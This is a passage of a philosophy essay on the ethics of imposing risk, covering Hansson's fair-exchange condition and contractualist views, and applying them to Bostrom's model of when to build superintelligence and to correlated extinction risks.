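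The roles are harder to separate in the case of self-driving cars, to which *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) applies Hansson's questions. A car travelling between a large truck and a small car has to keep some distance from each, and so distributes risk among the people in all three vehicles. The article points out that a distribution can look fair until we notice that some road users benefit less than others. It also finds the questions difficult to apply, because road users may be exposed, benefit and decide all at once, and their roles shift. The questions are easier to apply to a fixed installation, as in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*. This paper interprets the question about fairness as a demand not to add new risks to people who already carry others. We can ask whether a reactor site meets that demand even when nobody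 can estimate the risk well.

None of this settles whether a risk is permissible. An analyst who finds that the smelter's neighbours are only exposed to its risks knows whom she has to answer to, but she needs Hansson's condition, or some other principle, to decide whether the smelter may open.

### How wide the exchange may be

Whether a risk meets Hansson's condition depends heavily on which risks and benefits we put in the same system. If the system is the smelter alone, its neighbours get nothing in return for their risk, and the smelter must close. If the system is the whole economy, the neighbours have electricity, hospitals and roads that other people took risks to provide, and almost any single risk to them will look like part of a fair exchange.

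Hansson noticed this problem in standard risk analysis. He remarks that workers' protection against radiation may get a different priority depending on whether officials group it with other radiation issues or with other work environment issues. His own theory has the same problem in a more serious form, because a company that wants to expose people has every reason to count all the good things they already get from society. The company could also leave out a filter that would remove the fumes for a few cents per customer, since the neighbours may still gain from the whole system without it. A contractualist would compare running the smelter with and without the filter and require the filter. Hansson can get this result only by relying on the word "equitable".

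A related doubt concerns what a person's advantage is measured against. Hansson says that the lower class in his two-class society does slightly better than it would outside society. Nearly everyone is better off inside society than outside it, so this comparison rules out very little, and whether a risk is acceptable depends almost entirely on the demand for a fair share.

Drawing the system narrowly brings back the problem of paralysis. Suppose that an aeroplane exposes a hermit, who takes no part in the economy, to the 1 in 10^30 risk of death that Häggström would accept from a taxi driver. The hermit gets nothing in return, so the flight is impermissible if a fair exchange is necessary. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers avoiding such results by setting a threshold of risk below which nobody's rights are violated, or by allowing infringements but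 always compensating for them. It finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless somebody can give an adequate account of the threshold. Hansson's fair exchange is a third way to avoid paralysis, but only for risks to people who take part in the exchange.

Other defenders of the right have tried to handle such people differently. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons, and also a right, within limits, to act in ways that put others at risk. He then divides risks into two types. Prohibiting the first type in general would restrict people's freedom too much, and permitting the second type in general would endanger their well-being too much. Imposing risks of the second type requires sufficient reasons. On this view, the hermit has no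 complaint about a risk of the first type, even though he gains nothing, because the pilot's freedom counts. In *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024), Martin Smith looks instead to the nature of risk, and distinguishes risk that depends on how probable a harm is from risk that depends on how normal the harm would be.

Hansson could borrow Steigleder's idea for trivial risks and keep his own condition for serious ones. He would then need a line between them, and he doubted that a theory of rights could supply one. He reports that the thresholds usually proposed for ignoring a lethal risk lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, but notes that these are risks people accept, which need not be acceptable.

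### Unlike risks and fair shares

To judge whether an exchange of different risks and benefits is to someone's advantage, we have to know what each is worth to her. One of the two factories might slightly raise its neighbours' risk of cancer, while the other supplies them with cheaper paint. Hansson objects to adding up different people's gains and losses, but his condition still requires adding up each person's own, and he admits in a note that this has problems too. If we use the person's own values, someone who dreads cancer enough can reject every exchange that includes a risk of it, and so she has a veto again. If we use a public standard, officials may tell her that a system works to her advantage when she sincerely thinks it doesn't.

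She may also be unable to find out what she has given up. Hansson imagines three chemicals, with 1,000 people exposed to each. The first gives about five of them a liver cancer that is otherwise very rare, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1 to 1.5 percent. Statisticians can detect the extra five cases, but nobody can say which patients they are. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 percent, and even statisticians cannot detect the extra five cases. As a rule of thumb, he says, studies reliably detect only increases of about a tenth or more of the existing rate. If a disease already kills one person in ten, a chemical could therefore cause it to kill another one in a hundred of the people exposed without anyone detecting it. That is a hundred to ten thousand times the risk people usually regard as negligible. A company could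 offer the neighbours a fair price for every harm they can prove and still leave them much worse off.

Benefits need checking too. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which sets out how developers might argue that a system is ethically acceptable, quotes Hansson's remark that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". It asks developers to show that the benefits reach identified people or foreseeably can. In the two-factory case, you have to be someone who uses the other factory's product or gets something else from the system, not just someone who might buy the product.

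"Equitable" is the vaguest word in the condition. If it required everyone to bear the same risk, it would sometimes make everyone worse off. Suppose one way of organising dangerous work gives every worker a 2 percent risk of a fatal accident, while another gives half of them a 1 percent risk and the other half 1.5 percent. The second is less equal but better for every worker. *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* holds that a theory of risk must respect both equality and this kind of efficiency. Hansson's view can respect both because it requires fair shares of the advantages, which need not mean equal risks. But he doesn't say what makes a share fair, and he calls the 2004 rule a preliminary proposal that still needs specifying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the system can be required to remove or compensate for social inequalities caused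 by disease and disability. So if a chemical harms only people with a certain illness, a fair system cannot treat their illness simply as bad luck.

Contractualism could fill the gap if we call a system equitable when nobody could reasonably reject its rules. This standard would require the smelter's filter, and it would rule out the two-class society if the lower class could do much better while the upper class did only slightly worse. Hansson's condition would then add to contractualism only a guarantee that nobody bears the risks without any of the benefits. That is still a substantial addition, as the case of the patient who needs the drug shows.

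Neither part of the combined view deals much with how many people are at risk. The theory that requires both equality and efficiency also holds that it should matter whether ten people or ten million each face the same small risk. Hansson considers each person separately, so if the exchange is fair to one of them, it is equally fair to all ten million.

### Whether any exchange can cover total loss

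After an ordinary accident, the exchange continues. Bob dies, but his widow still uses the roads, an insurer can pay her, and the city can lower the speed limit. People can correct a system that has treated someone badly, so it makes sense to ask them to keep seeking justice. After a nuclear war that killed everybody, nobody would be left to correct the system or receive compensation, and any obligation left by overriding someone's right would never be met.

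Hansson uses nuclear war to set an absolute limit to risk analysis. He argues that luck averages out over many road accidents, but that a nuclear war could not be averaged out even if every human decision aimed to maximise expected value. He does not set the same limit on his own condition, and its wording does not imply one. The condition requires the system to work to each person's advantage. Since he allows driving, and Bob's death was no advantage to Bob, he must mean advantage judged beforehand.

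A gamble with everyone's life can meet Hansson's condition if we judge it beforehand. If a project had a one in a million chance of killing us all and would otherwise cure a common cancer, each person's expected loss would be 0.00001 points, and someone with even a small chance of that cancer would have a far larger expected gain. Ex ante contractualism has the same weakness, and both would allow the vaccine that fails for 19 percent of children. To rule out such gambles, Hansson would have to add a limit on how much one exchange may put at stake, or rely on the fact that we rarely know the probabilities of such events.

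The requirement of a fair share is a more promising obstacle, because a global catastrophe would harm people who do not share in the benefits. Steigleder discusses catastrophic risks separately, along with the state's obligations in dealing with them, but the people at risk may live under many different states. *Gain-of-Function Research* applies Hansson's condition to laboratory work whose accidents could start a pandemic. An escaped virus would spread beyond the countries that had paid for the research or could afford the resulting vaccines. If a fair exchange is necessary, the experiments would have to wait until people elsewhere had a real share in the benefits, however small the chance of an escape.

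## Can large enough benefits justify the gamble to each person?

A project that could kill everyone might still pass the ex ante test, or meet Hansson's condition, if each person stood to gain enough from it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), a working paper, makes the strongest case that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is such a project. The paper surprised some of Bostrom's readers because he is a philosopher known for urging people to take the risk of human extinction seriously.

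Bostrom looks for the launch date that would give people alive today the most life on average. His approach isn't contractualist, because he doesn't ask what anyone could reasonably reject. But he takes a person-affecting stance, which means he counts only the interests of people who already exist. An ex ante contractualist can use his model to estimate each person's prospect, which she needs to do before she can compare their complaints.

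### An operation for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with advanced heart disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery. Without surgery, she can expect to live for several more months, with a slowly rising daily risk of death. Surgery might kill her, but if it goes well she gains many years in better health. Critics of AI companies often compare the race to build superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks that comparison is wrong because people who refuse to build it will die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from illness and old age.

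Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. Suppose also that a successful launch leads to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, so they would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

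(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If nobody cures ageing and a successful launch adds only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If life afterwards is also twice as good, the limits rise to 98.6 and 66.7 percent.

Bostrom adds that people could tolerate an even higher chance of building a hostile superintelligence, since it might not kill everyone. But the worst outcome in his model is a quick death. People who survived under a hostile system, or under a small group that controlled a powerful one, might have lives worse than death, and counting that possibility would lower the acceptable risk.

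### What a delay is worth

The 97 percent figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. An ex ante contractualist has to compare launching now with the best alternative for each person, which may be to launch later.

Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant rate m₀ of 1 in 40 a year before a launch and m₁ of 1 in 1,400 a year after a successful one. Safety research meanwhile lowers the risk of the launch by a fixed proportion each year. If that risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the best time to wait is

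t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. For example, suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The best date for the average person is then 9.4 years away, when the risk will be about 19 percent. By then, another year of safety work would raise the chance that the launch succeeds by about two percentage points, but the chance of dying during that year would cancel the gain. Launching at once would cost the average person about 210 expected years compared with waiting. That is a very large complaint, although launching at once would still be far better for her than never launching.

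The best wait depends on both the size of the risk and how fast safety research reduces it. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone facing a 50 percent risk should wait 3.9 years if researchers can halve it every year, but should launch at once if they can reduce it by only 1 percent a year, because waiting would achieve too little. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months.

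These results change if people care less about years further in the future. With a discount of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years now and 40 years are worth about 18. If the only alternative is never to launch, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 percent, and the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. Discounting can also favor an earlier launch if life afterward would be much better than life now, because an impatient person wants that improvement sooner.

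Bostrom also considers that each extra year of life may matter less than the one before. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He therefore uses a curve of diminishing value that health economists have fitted to people's attitudes to length of life. Suppose life after a launch is twice as good, the discount rate is 3 percent, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Using this curve raises the best wait before launching from 6.7 years to 8.4.

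In a more detailed model, he assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of the launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan is then often to build it quickly and pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could move the work to less careful countries or become a permanent ban, and says that his models do not by themselves support any policy.

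### Patients who cannot wait equally long

The best launch date differs from person to person. Bostrom says that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. Those in the first group have less to lose, and many of them can't wait for better odds.

To apply the ex ante test to this conflict, take an eighty-year-old woman with eight expected years left and a twenty-year-old man with sixty. Both will get the 1,400 years if a launch succeeds, and the risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. By Bostrom's formulas, the woman does best if the launch happens now, which gives her 700 expected years. The man does best if it happens in almost 13 years, when the risk will be 13 percent. Waiting until then raises his expected years from 700 to 996 but lowers hers to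 254, because she has only a one in five chance of living that long.

Her complaint against his date is therefore 446 years, and his complaint against hers is 296. If these were the only dates, an ex ante contractualist would have to launch now. An intermediate date, 3.8 years from now, is better. The risk would then be 34 percent, and each of them would lose about 118 expected years compared with the date they prefer.

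If we add one patient with a year to live, the date that minimizes the strongest complaint moves to about six months from now, when the risk would still be 47 percent. The date would stay the same even if there were eight billion twenty-year-olds and only one patient, because under the individualist restriction we cannot add up people's complaints. This result is hard to accept. Scanlon's revised theory could avoid it, because the young people's reasons also concern life and death and so are relevant to the patient's.

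A contractualist might also think that the worse off someone is, the stronger their complaint. We would then have to decide whether the old or the young are worse off. Bostrom considers several answers, including that the old are worse off because they have less time left, and that the young are worse off because they have lived less so far. He rejects the second view with an example in which a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old will both die at thirty unless they get a drug that would let them live to fifty, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the child has the stronger claim just for having lived less.

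Bostrom also considers the view that about seventy years make a full life, and that more would add little. If so, the eighty-year-old has little to gain from a launch and the twenty-year-old has fifty years to lose, so it would be best to wait much longer. Bostrom thinks the view is appealing because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He adds that old people value their lives more than others suppose, citing a 1998 study in which Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month.

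His argument shows that an eighty-first year can be well worth having, but not that missing the years from 80 to 1,400 is the same kind of loss as dying at 20. The patient's power to set the date depends on treating every year alike.

### Whether the operation would work

All these figures assume that everyone who survives a launch gets 1,400 more years. Bostrom calls this conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But he supports it by describing what such an AI might invent, including ways to regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. He has no past results to cite, as a surgeon recommending a heart bypass would, because nobody has launched a superintelligence before.

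We can add this doubt to his simple model by supposing that someone who survives the launch has only a one in ten chance of getting the extra years and otherwise lives out her ordinary 40. The table shows the highest risk at which launching would still be in her interest, compared with never launching.

| | Extra years bring her total to 1,400 | Extra years bring her total to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's simple model | 97% | 33% |
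| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 15% |
| One in ten chance of the extra years | 77% | 5% |
| Both changes | 7% | 2% |

Neither change alone brings the limit for the longer life below Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, but together they do. Someone who finds the gamble attractive must therefore be patient and confident in the medicine. Many people would have much less than a one in ten chance of receiving the medicine.

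The timing of the benefits matters too. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and more time to reach most of the world. But in his model, death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds. If the therapies took five years to arrive, the patient with one year to live would have less than a 1 percent chance of receiving them. She would have almost no complaint against delaying the launch, and the twenty-year-old would have a much stronger claim to a later date.

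Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching superintelligence if we became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years without it. Waiting that long would then harm people about as much as a delay of less than ten years does now. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. A contractualist should count it among the alternatives, because a person can reasonably object to a dangerous operation when there is a good chance that a safe pill will arrive in time.

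### Operating without asking

Bostrom's heart patient decides for herself whether to have surgery. If she refused and the surgeon operated anyway, he would wrong her even if the odds were good and she survived. In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent and calls the omission elitist. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

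Bostrom's defenders can answer that a patient needs to know the odds before she decides, and that calculating them does not take the decision away from her. This describes the paper fairly, since it does not say who should choose the launch date. Häggström expects a similar defence. He predicts that Bostrom, if challenged, will say he only worked out what follows from one perspective, and he thinks Bostrom should answer for choosing to publish that perspective first. The online version of Bostrom's paper opens with a note that it leaves out other important factors and that a planned analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction may never get done.

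The surgeon's duty to respect a refusal is hard to apply to superintelligence. When one heart patient refuses, the others can still have their operations, but no one can launch superintelligence only for the people who agree to it. A closer comparison is a surgeon who can operate only on a whole ward at once. If some of the patients refuse and others beg her to start, she will go against someone's wishes whether or not she operates.

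A contractualist gives neither group a veto. The patients who refuse can complain about the risk of being killed and about having no control over their own bodies. The others can complain that they will die of a disease the surgeon could have treated. Someone who thinks killing people is harder to justify than failing to save them will side with those who refuse, but that alone may not be enough. Suppose we count a year lost through a failed launch ten times as heavily as a year that someone fails to gain. The arithmetic is the same as for the one in ten chance, so the limit is 77 percent if a success brings 1,400 years and 5 percent if it brings 60. The difference between killing and failing to save therefore matters much more if the benefits are modest.

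Häggström's majority vote would give people a say, which contractualists agree they have reason to want. But a vote counts everyone equally regardless of how much each has at stake, so the young could outvote the dying patient however strong her complaint. A majority could also approve the gamble and expose a reluctant minority to a risk they have good reason to reject.

### Refusing a favourable bet

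Häggström also doubts that most people would want the bet. He imagines asking the average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He expects that most people would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. Someone might reply that these people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he objects to giving everyone a 95 percent chance of being killed for the sake of longer lives.

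This is a guess, not a survey result, but Häggström has this attitude himself. He is 58, so he probably has fewer than 40 years left. Under Bostrom's model he should therefore accept a higher risk than the average person, but he finds the idea of rushing ahead abhorrent.

If a person cares only about how long she lives and refuses a 1 percent risk of death for a chance of 1,400 years, she must value the 1,400 years at no more than about 1.01 times her remaining 40. Few people can value a long and healthy life so little. She probably doesn't believe the offer, or cares about something the model leaves out, such as whether her children grow up. Bostrom thinks people's concern for each other roughly cancels out, since grandparents would delay a launch for their grandchildren and grandchildren would hurry it for their grandparents. Häggström answers that he also cares about future generations,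 whom Bostrom leaves out.

She may also be cautious. Bostrom's curve of diminishing value allows for some caution, but not much. Someone whose preferences match the curve would refuse the coin flip but accept up to a 40 percent risk of immediate death to double her remaining life. Under the most cautious such curve he considers, she would still accept about 36 percent. A doctor would not call a heart patient unreasonable for refusing surgery on those terms.

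A patient who refuses surgery mostly affects herself, however, while someone who could stop a launch would affect everybody who wanted it. So we have to decide whose attitude to risk determines how strong a complaint is. Suppose the choice is between launching at a 20 percent risk and never launching. One man values every year equally, while the woman who refuses the 1 percent risk values 1,400 years at only 1.01 times her remaining life. We can measure their complaints in ordinary remaining lifetimes of 40 years. If nobody launches, the man misses an expected gain of 0.8 × 35 − 1, or 27 lifetimes. If the launch goes ahead, the woman's expected loss is 1 − 0.8 × 1.01, or about a fifth of a lifetime. An ex ante contractualist who accepts both valuations has to side with the man. But Hansson's condition requires that every exposed person benefit, so the woman could stop the launch. Letting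 people use their own values therefore favours the person keenest to launch under ex ante contractualism and the most cautious person under Hansson's condition.

Scanlon's generic reasons avoid both results because they do not depend on how strongly a particular person wants something. Everyone has strong reason to want to survive the next few years. It is much less clear that the wish to live for 1,400 years deserves 35 times as much weight as the wish to live out an ordinary life, even if one man sincerely feels that way.

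A standard of this kind would also apply to the people who make the decision. Häggström's taxi driver may be happy to risk his own life to save five minutes, but this gives his passengers no reason to accept the jump. Likewise, executives may like the odds of a launch, but that gives no one else a reason to accept it. They could point to the research behind Bostrom's curve, but it describes typical attitudes to length of life. Many reasonable people are more cautious than that, and the launch has to be justifiable to them as well.

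## Does it matter that everyone would die together?

The launch that Bostrom describes would either succeed or kill everyone at once. This makes it a correlated risk, one that harms everyone exposed to it or no one. Contractualists have mostly worked out their theories on risks such as cars and faulty vaccines, which kill a few people while the rest go on living.

Suppose two hazards each give every one of eight billion people a 1 percent risk of death. The first is scattered, so that each person's fate is independent of everyone else's, as with a vaccine that has rare side effects. About 80 million people will die, and the number is very unlikely to be more than 50,000 above or below that. The chance that nobody dies is 0.99 to the eight-billionth power, or about one in 10 to the 35 millionth. The second hazard is shared, with a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people and a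 99 percent chance of killing nobody. It also causes 80 million deaths on average, although that is not a possible death toll.

An ex ante contractualist sees no difference between the shared hazard and the scattered one. On the ten-point scale, a 1 percent risk of death is an expected loss of 0.1 points, and each person has that complaint whether or not the others would die with her. Ex post discounting treats the two hazards differently because it starts from whoever would end up worst off. Someone is almost certain to die from the scattered hazard, so the complaint against it keeps almost its full strength. The shared hazard has a 99 percent chance of harming no one, so the complaint against it is much weaker.

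| | Scattered hazard | Shared hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Chance that anybody dies | almost 100% | 1% |
| Strongest complaint, ex ante | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Strongest complaint, ex post discounting | almost 10 | 0.1 |

Suppose that stopping either hazard would cause one man to lose his hand, a loss of one point. The ex ante contractualist stops neither. The ex post contractualist stops the scattered hazard but not the shared one, and so accepts a 1 percent chance of human extinction to save one man's hand. Rüger's expected strongest complaint gives the same result as the ex post view.

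Steuwer's imagined gas over California is a smaller case of the same kind. It has a one in forty million chance of turning toxic, so it kills one person on average, as the roulette wheel does. Under ex post discounting, the government should take Johnson's leg rather than use the wheel, but should release the gas rather than take his leg.

Deaths can also be partly correlated. If humanity were divided into 100 groups of 80 million, each with an independent 1 percent chance of dying out, the chance that at least one group dies out would be 63 percent, so the strongest complaint would be 6.3 points. If the groups could only die out together, still with a 1 percent chance, the strongest complaint would fall to 0.1 points. A company whose product would kill people at random could therefore make the product easier to justify by redesigning it to kill either everyone or no one, even if the change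 made nobody safer.

### Whether the leniency is a mistake

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, thinks the difference between the two kinds of risk is less strange than it looks. On her view, an average number of deaths matters morally only when we can use it to predict what will happen, because what we can expect to happen determines what we can say to the people who lose out. If the man gives up his hand to stop the scattered hazard, we can tell him that about 80 million people would otherwise have died. If he gives it up to stop the shared hazard, we can only tell him that everybody might have died, and that very probably nobody would have.

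This difference is real, but it doesn't show that a 1 percent chance of killing everyone is easy to justify. Häggström's taxi was a correlated risk too, since the crash would have killed everyone in the car. Although the driver could expect nobody to die, the jump was wrong because five minutes of anyone's time is worth much less than 0.1 points. Both views therefore forbid gambling with everyone's life for small gains. They become lenient only when somebody has a larger claim on the other side, such as the man with the hand.

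A principle that allows a 1 percent risk of everyone dying whenever this would save a hand might apply many times. Humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 such gambles and a 5 percent chance of surviving 300. The complaint of someone exposed to the whole series would grow from 0.1 points for one gamble to 6.3 for 100 and 9.5 for 300. A defender of the gamble could propose a principle that permits it only once, but would then have to explain why this occasion deserves the exception when others with something to gain will want it as well.

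The outcomes also differ in how equal they are. The scattered hazard leaves 80 million people dead while the others keep whatever benefits the activity brought. The victims can object both to dying and to others profiting from what killed them. No one can make the second objection to the shared hazard, so someone who cares about equality of outcome has a reason to find the scattered hazard worse. But this reason seems too weak to explain a hundredfold difference, because a victim objects mainly to her own death, and her neighbours' survival is a small part of her complaint.

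Bostrom's simple model, in which launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to about 97 percent, gives a more extreme test. A launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everybody and a 3 percent chance of giving everybody 1,400 years raises each person's life expectancy from 40 years to 42. So does a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people, picked at random, and give the other 240 million 1,400 years each. Most people would call the second launch monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer it to the first, since 240 million survivors could rebuild a society. If we reject the second launch, it seems that we must also reject the first.

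One could object that the deal with survivors involves picking people out and killing them, whereas the gamble only lets a technology go ahead. Frick's decomposition test does forbid a lottery followed by executions. But suppose the launch itself releases a virus that three people in a hundred happen to survive. Then nobody has to kill an already identified person, yet the deal is hardly more attractive. An egalitarian could reject it because it makes a few people enormously fortunate while everyone else dies. That may be part of what is wrong with the deal, but the main problem is surely the 7.8 billion deaths.

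Ex post discounting doesn't favour the gamble here, because it discounts the benefits as well as the harm. If every year of life counts equally, the strongest complaint against the deal with survivors is 40 lost years and the strongest complaint against refusing it is 1,360 missed years, so an ex post contractualist has to accept the deal. She also has to accept the gamble, though only narrowly, because the discounted complaints are 38.8 years against accepting it and 40.8 against refusing. To reject the deal, she has to say that dying now is a worse loss than missing any number of extra centuries. She must then reject the gamble even more firmly, since accepting it carries a 97 percent chance of the worse loss, while refusing it carries only a 3 percent chance of the lesser one. The leniency towards extinction is therefore a problem mainly when the chance of extinction is small.

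### Eight billion people and one

The individualist restriction faces a further objection when the chance is small. If we never add up different people's complaints, a 1 percent threat to everybody counts for no more than a 1 percent threat to one hermit. The strongest complaint is 0.1 points in both cases, so the man keeps his hand.

Contractualists can say that numbers break ties, so if we can remove the threat either from the hermit or from everybody else, we should leave the hermit exposed. This only covers cases where the stakes are equal, and the man would lose more by losing his hand than anyone else would by facing a 1 percent risk. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a paper from Rethink Priorities, extends the idea to unequal stakes. Suppose we can save either Nora's life or some other people from permanent paraplegia. If there is only one other person, we should save Nora. If there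 are two and we still save Nora, the additional person can object that we acted as if she were not there. So we owe her some response, perhaps a lottery weighted heavily towards Nora. Each further person strengthens the case for the larger group, until saving them is the only acceptable choice. The argument doesn't extend to paper cuts, because each one is too trivial next to a death to count at all.

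The steps may not lead there, because each additional person could improve the group's odds by less than the one before, so that the odds never reach certainty. But the conclusion is plausible even if this argument for it is shaky, and many contractualists now accept some version of it. They add up complaints that are relevant, meaning close enough in strength to the strongest complaint on the other side.

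The question for extinction is then whether a 1 percent risk of death is more like paraplegia or more like a paper cut. Rethink Priorities imagines that Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1 percent chance, and we can remove either her risk or theirs. Removing theirs would save two lives on average and removing hers only half a life, but Rethink Priorities thinks Amy's claim probably wins. Curran uses a test drawn from Voorhoeve's work. A small harm is relevant to a large one only if you would be allowed to refuse the small harm when accepting it would save someone else from the large one. In her example, Harry is the only person who can help a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road. He has to cross despite a very small chance that a car will kill him, so very small risks of death are not relevant to a death.

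Harry's duty depends on how dangerous the road is. If crossing meant a 1 percent chance of being killed, many people would think it brave of him to cross and would not blame him for staying. A 1 percent risk would then pass the test, which also casts doubt on the verdict about Amy. Passing doesn't prove that the risk is relevant, because Curran states the test only as a necessary condition. But if a 1 percent risk is relevant, eight billion such risks outweigh the loss of one man's hand, or even his life. A contractualist of this kind can take a 1 percent chance of extinction as seriously as most people do, but she still gives no weight to a one in a million chance when somebody on the other side is certain to die. Her verdict has to change somewhere between those two risks, and a modest change in the estimated risk could reverse it.

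Another reply is to treat any risk of death, however small, as different in kind from an annoyance. Steuwer considers this as a way for the ex post contractualist to add up the Californians' complaints about the gas without also letting the football fans' complaints outweigh Jones's. He rejects it, first because an ex ante contractualist could say the same thing and protect the Californians from the wheel as well, so the ex post view would lose one of its main attractions. The reply also gives tiny risks too much weight. We should spare a million people from missing part of the match rather than spare one person a one in forty million chance of death. And if we could save only one of two strangers, and one rescue needed an ambulance that put someone at a minute risk, the reply would require us to save the other stranger for that reason alone. Steuwer concludes that the ex post contractualist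 has to let the government release the gas.

His objections have less force against a 1 percent risk of death, which nobody would compare with missing part of a football match. But relying on the size of the risk means giving up the idea that death is different in kind from lesser harms.

Curran discusses a similar proposal, to decide whether a complaint is relevant before discounting it. One person's death is always relevant to another's, so we could add up the complaints of everyone whom a catastrophe might kill and only then multiply the total by the probability of the catastrophe. She objects that this would make ordinary risks impossible to justify. Suppose a new flight path would shorten many journeys but create a tiny chance that a plane falls on the only inhabitant of a remote island. Convenience is never relevant to a death, so we could not open the route however small the chance.

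### People who would never be born

After extinction, nobody else would be born. Many people think this makes it far worse than a disaster that leaves some survivors, but contractualists find it hard to agree, because a complaint has to belong to somebody. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two.

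Under contractualism, people may object only on their own behalf. A person who never exists bears no burden, and the end of civilisation is not in itself a loss to anyone in particular. If everybody freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result, it seems humanity could die out without anyone being wronged. A contractualist who compares Bostrom's gamble with the deal that leaves 240 million survivors also can't appeal to the survivors' descendants. She may still regret the loss of civilisation, but she can't say that it wrongs anyone.

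The reasons Finneron-Burns accepts can make extinction worse for each person than an ordinary death. People care about what happens to their children and whether their work will outlast them. A woman killed by the scattered hazard will probably leave her children alive, while the shared hazard would kill them with her. She therefore has a stronger complaint against the shared hazard, and she makes it on her own behalf. This lets contractualists treat a threat to everybody as worse than the same threat to one person without adding up different people's complaints. Her complaint might be two or three times stronger as a result, but not eight billion times stronger.

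Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, answer both Finneron-Burns and Frick, who also doubts that the loss of future lives makes extinction wrong. They argue that nothing inherent in this kind of contractualism prevents it from giving weight to people who might never exist, so anyone who thinks those lives don't count needs a further argument. They are right that the word "each" in "justifiable to each person" does not by itself tell us who is included. But including everyone who might exist creates a problem, because couples who decide against having a child would have to justify themselves to the child they did not have, who would seem to have lost a whole life.

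Rethink Priorities would grant claims to possible people but argues that each claim would be minute. It estimates that a man produces two trillion sperm in his lifetime and that a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so any particular child a couple could have is extremely unlikely to exist. The argument works if we consider each possible genetic combination separately, as an ex ante contractualist would. An ex post contractualist could make a claim on behalf of "the first child born in 2200", whoever that turns out to be, who will almost certainly exist if humanity lasts that long. Steuwer would answer that this description does not yet refer to anybody.

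### Failing to reduce a danger and creating one

Curran doesn't rely on any of this. She assumes that future people will have complaints just as living people do, and argues that those complaints would still be too weak to direct what we do now. She is arguing against longtermism, the view that we often have most reason to improve the prospects of people in the very far future. Longtermists point out that there may be a vast number of these people. Curran cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill of at least 100 trillion. With that many people, a tiny improvement in each one's prospects adds up to an enormous total, but contractualists don't add up improvements to different people's prospects.

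In Curran's example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay either for a treatment that is almost certain to save ten dying patients or for AI safety research that would halve a one in a million risk of a catastrophe killing 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives on average, but it gives each person an expected gain of only 0.000005 points, while each patient gains almost ten from the treatment. So an ex ante contractualist treats the patients. If the deaths would happen independently, an ex post contractualist could choose the research, because about 50 more people would die without it. But an AI catastrophe is very unlikely and would kill everyone together, so she has to discount each complaint almost to nothing and treat the patients as well.

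Rethink Priorities reaches a similar verdict about the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets in poor countries. It uses the common assumption that efforts against extinction might reduce the risk by one chance in 10,000. For eight billion people, that saves 800,000 lives on average, but each living person gains only 0.001 points, while some of the children who get a bednet gain much more. Rethink Priorities concedes that the result would be different if AI is dangerous enough to people alive now and a donor could reduce that danger enough, but it doubts that most people hold such views.

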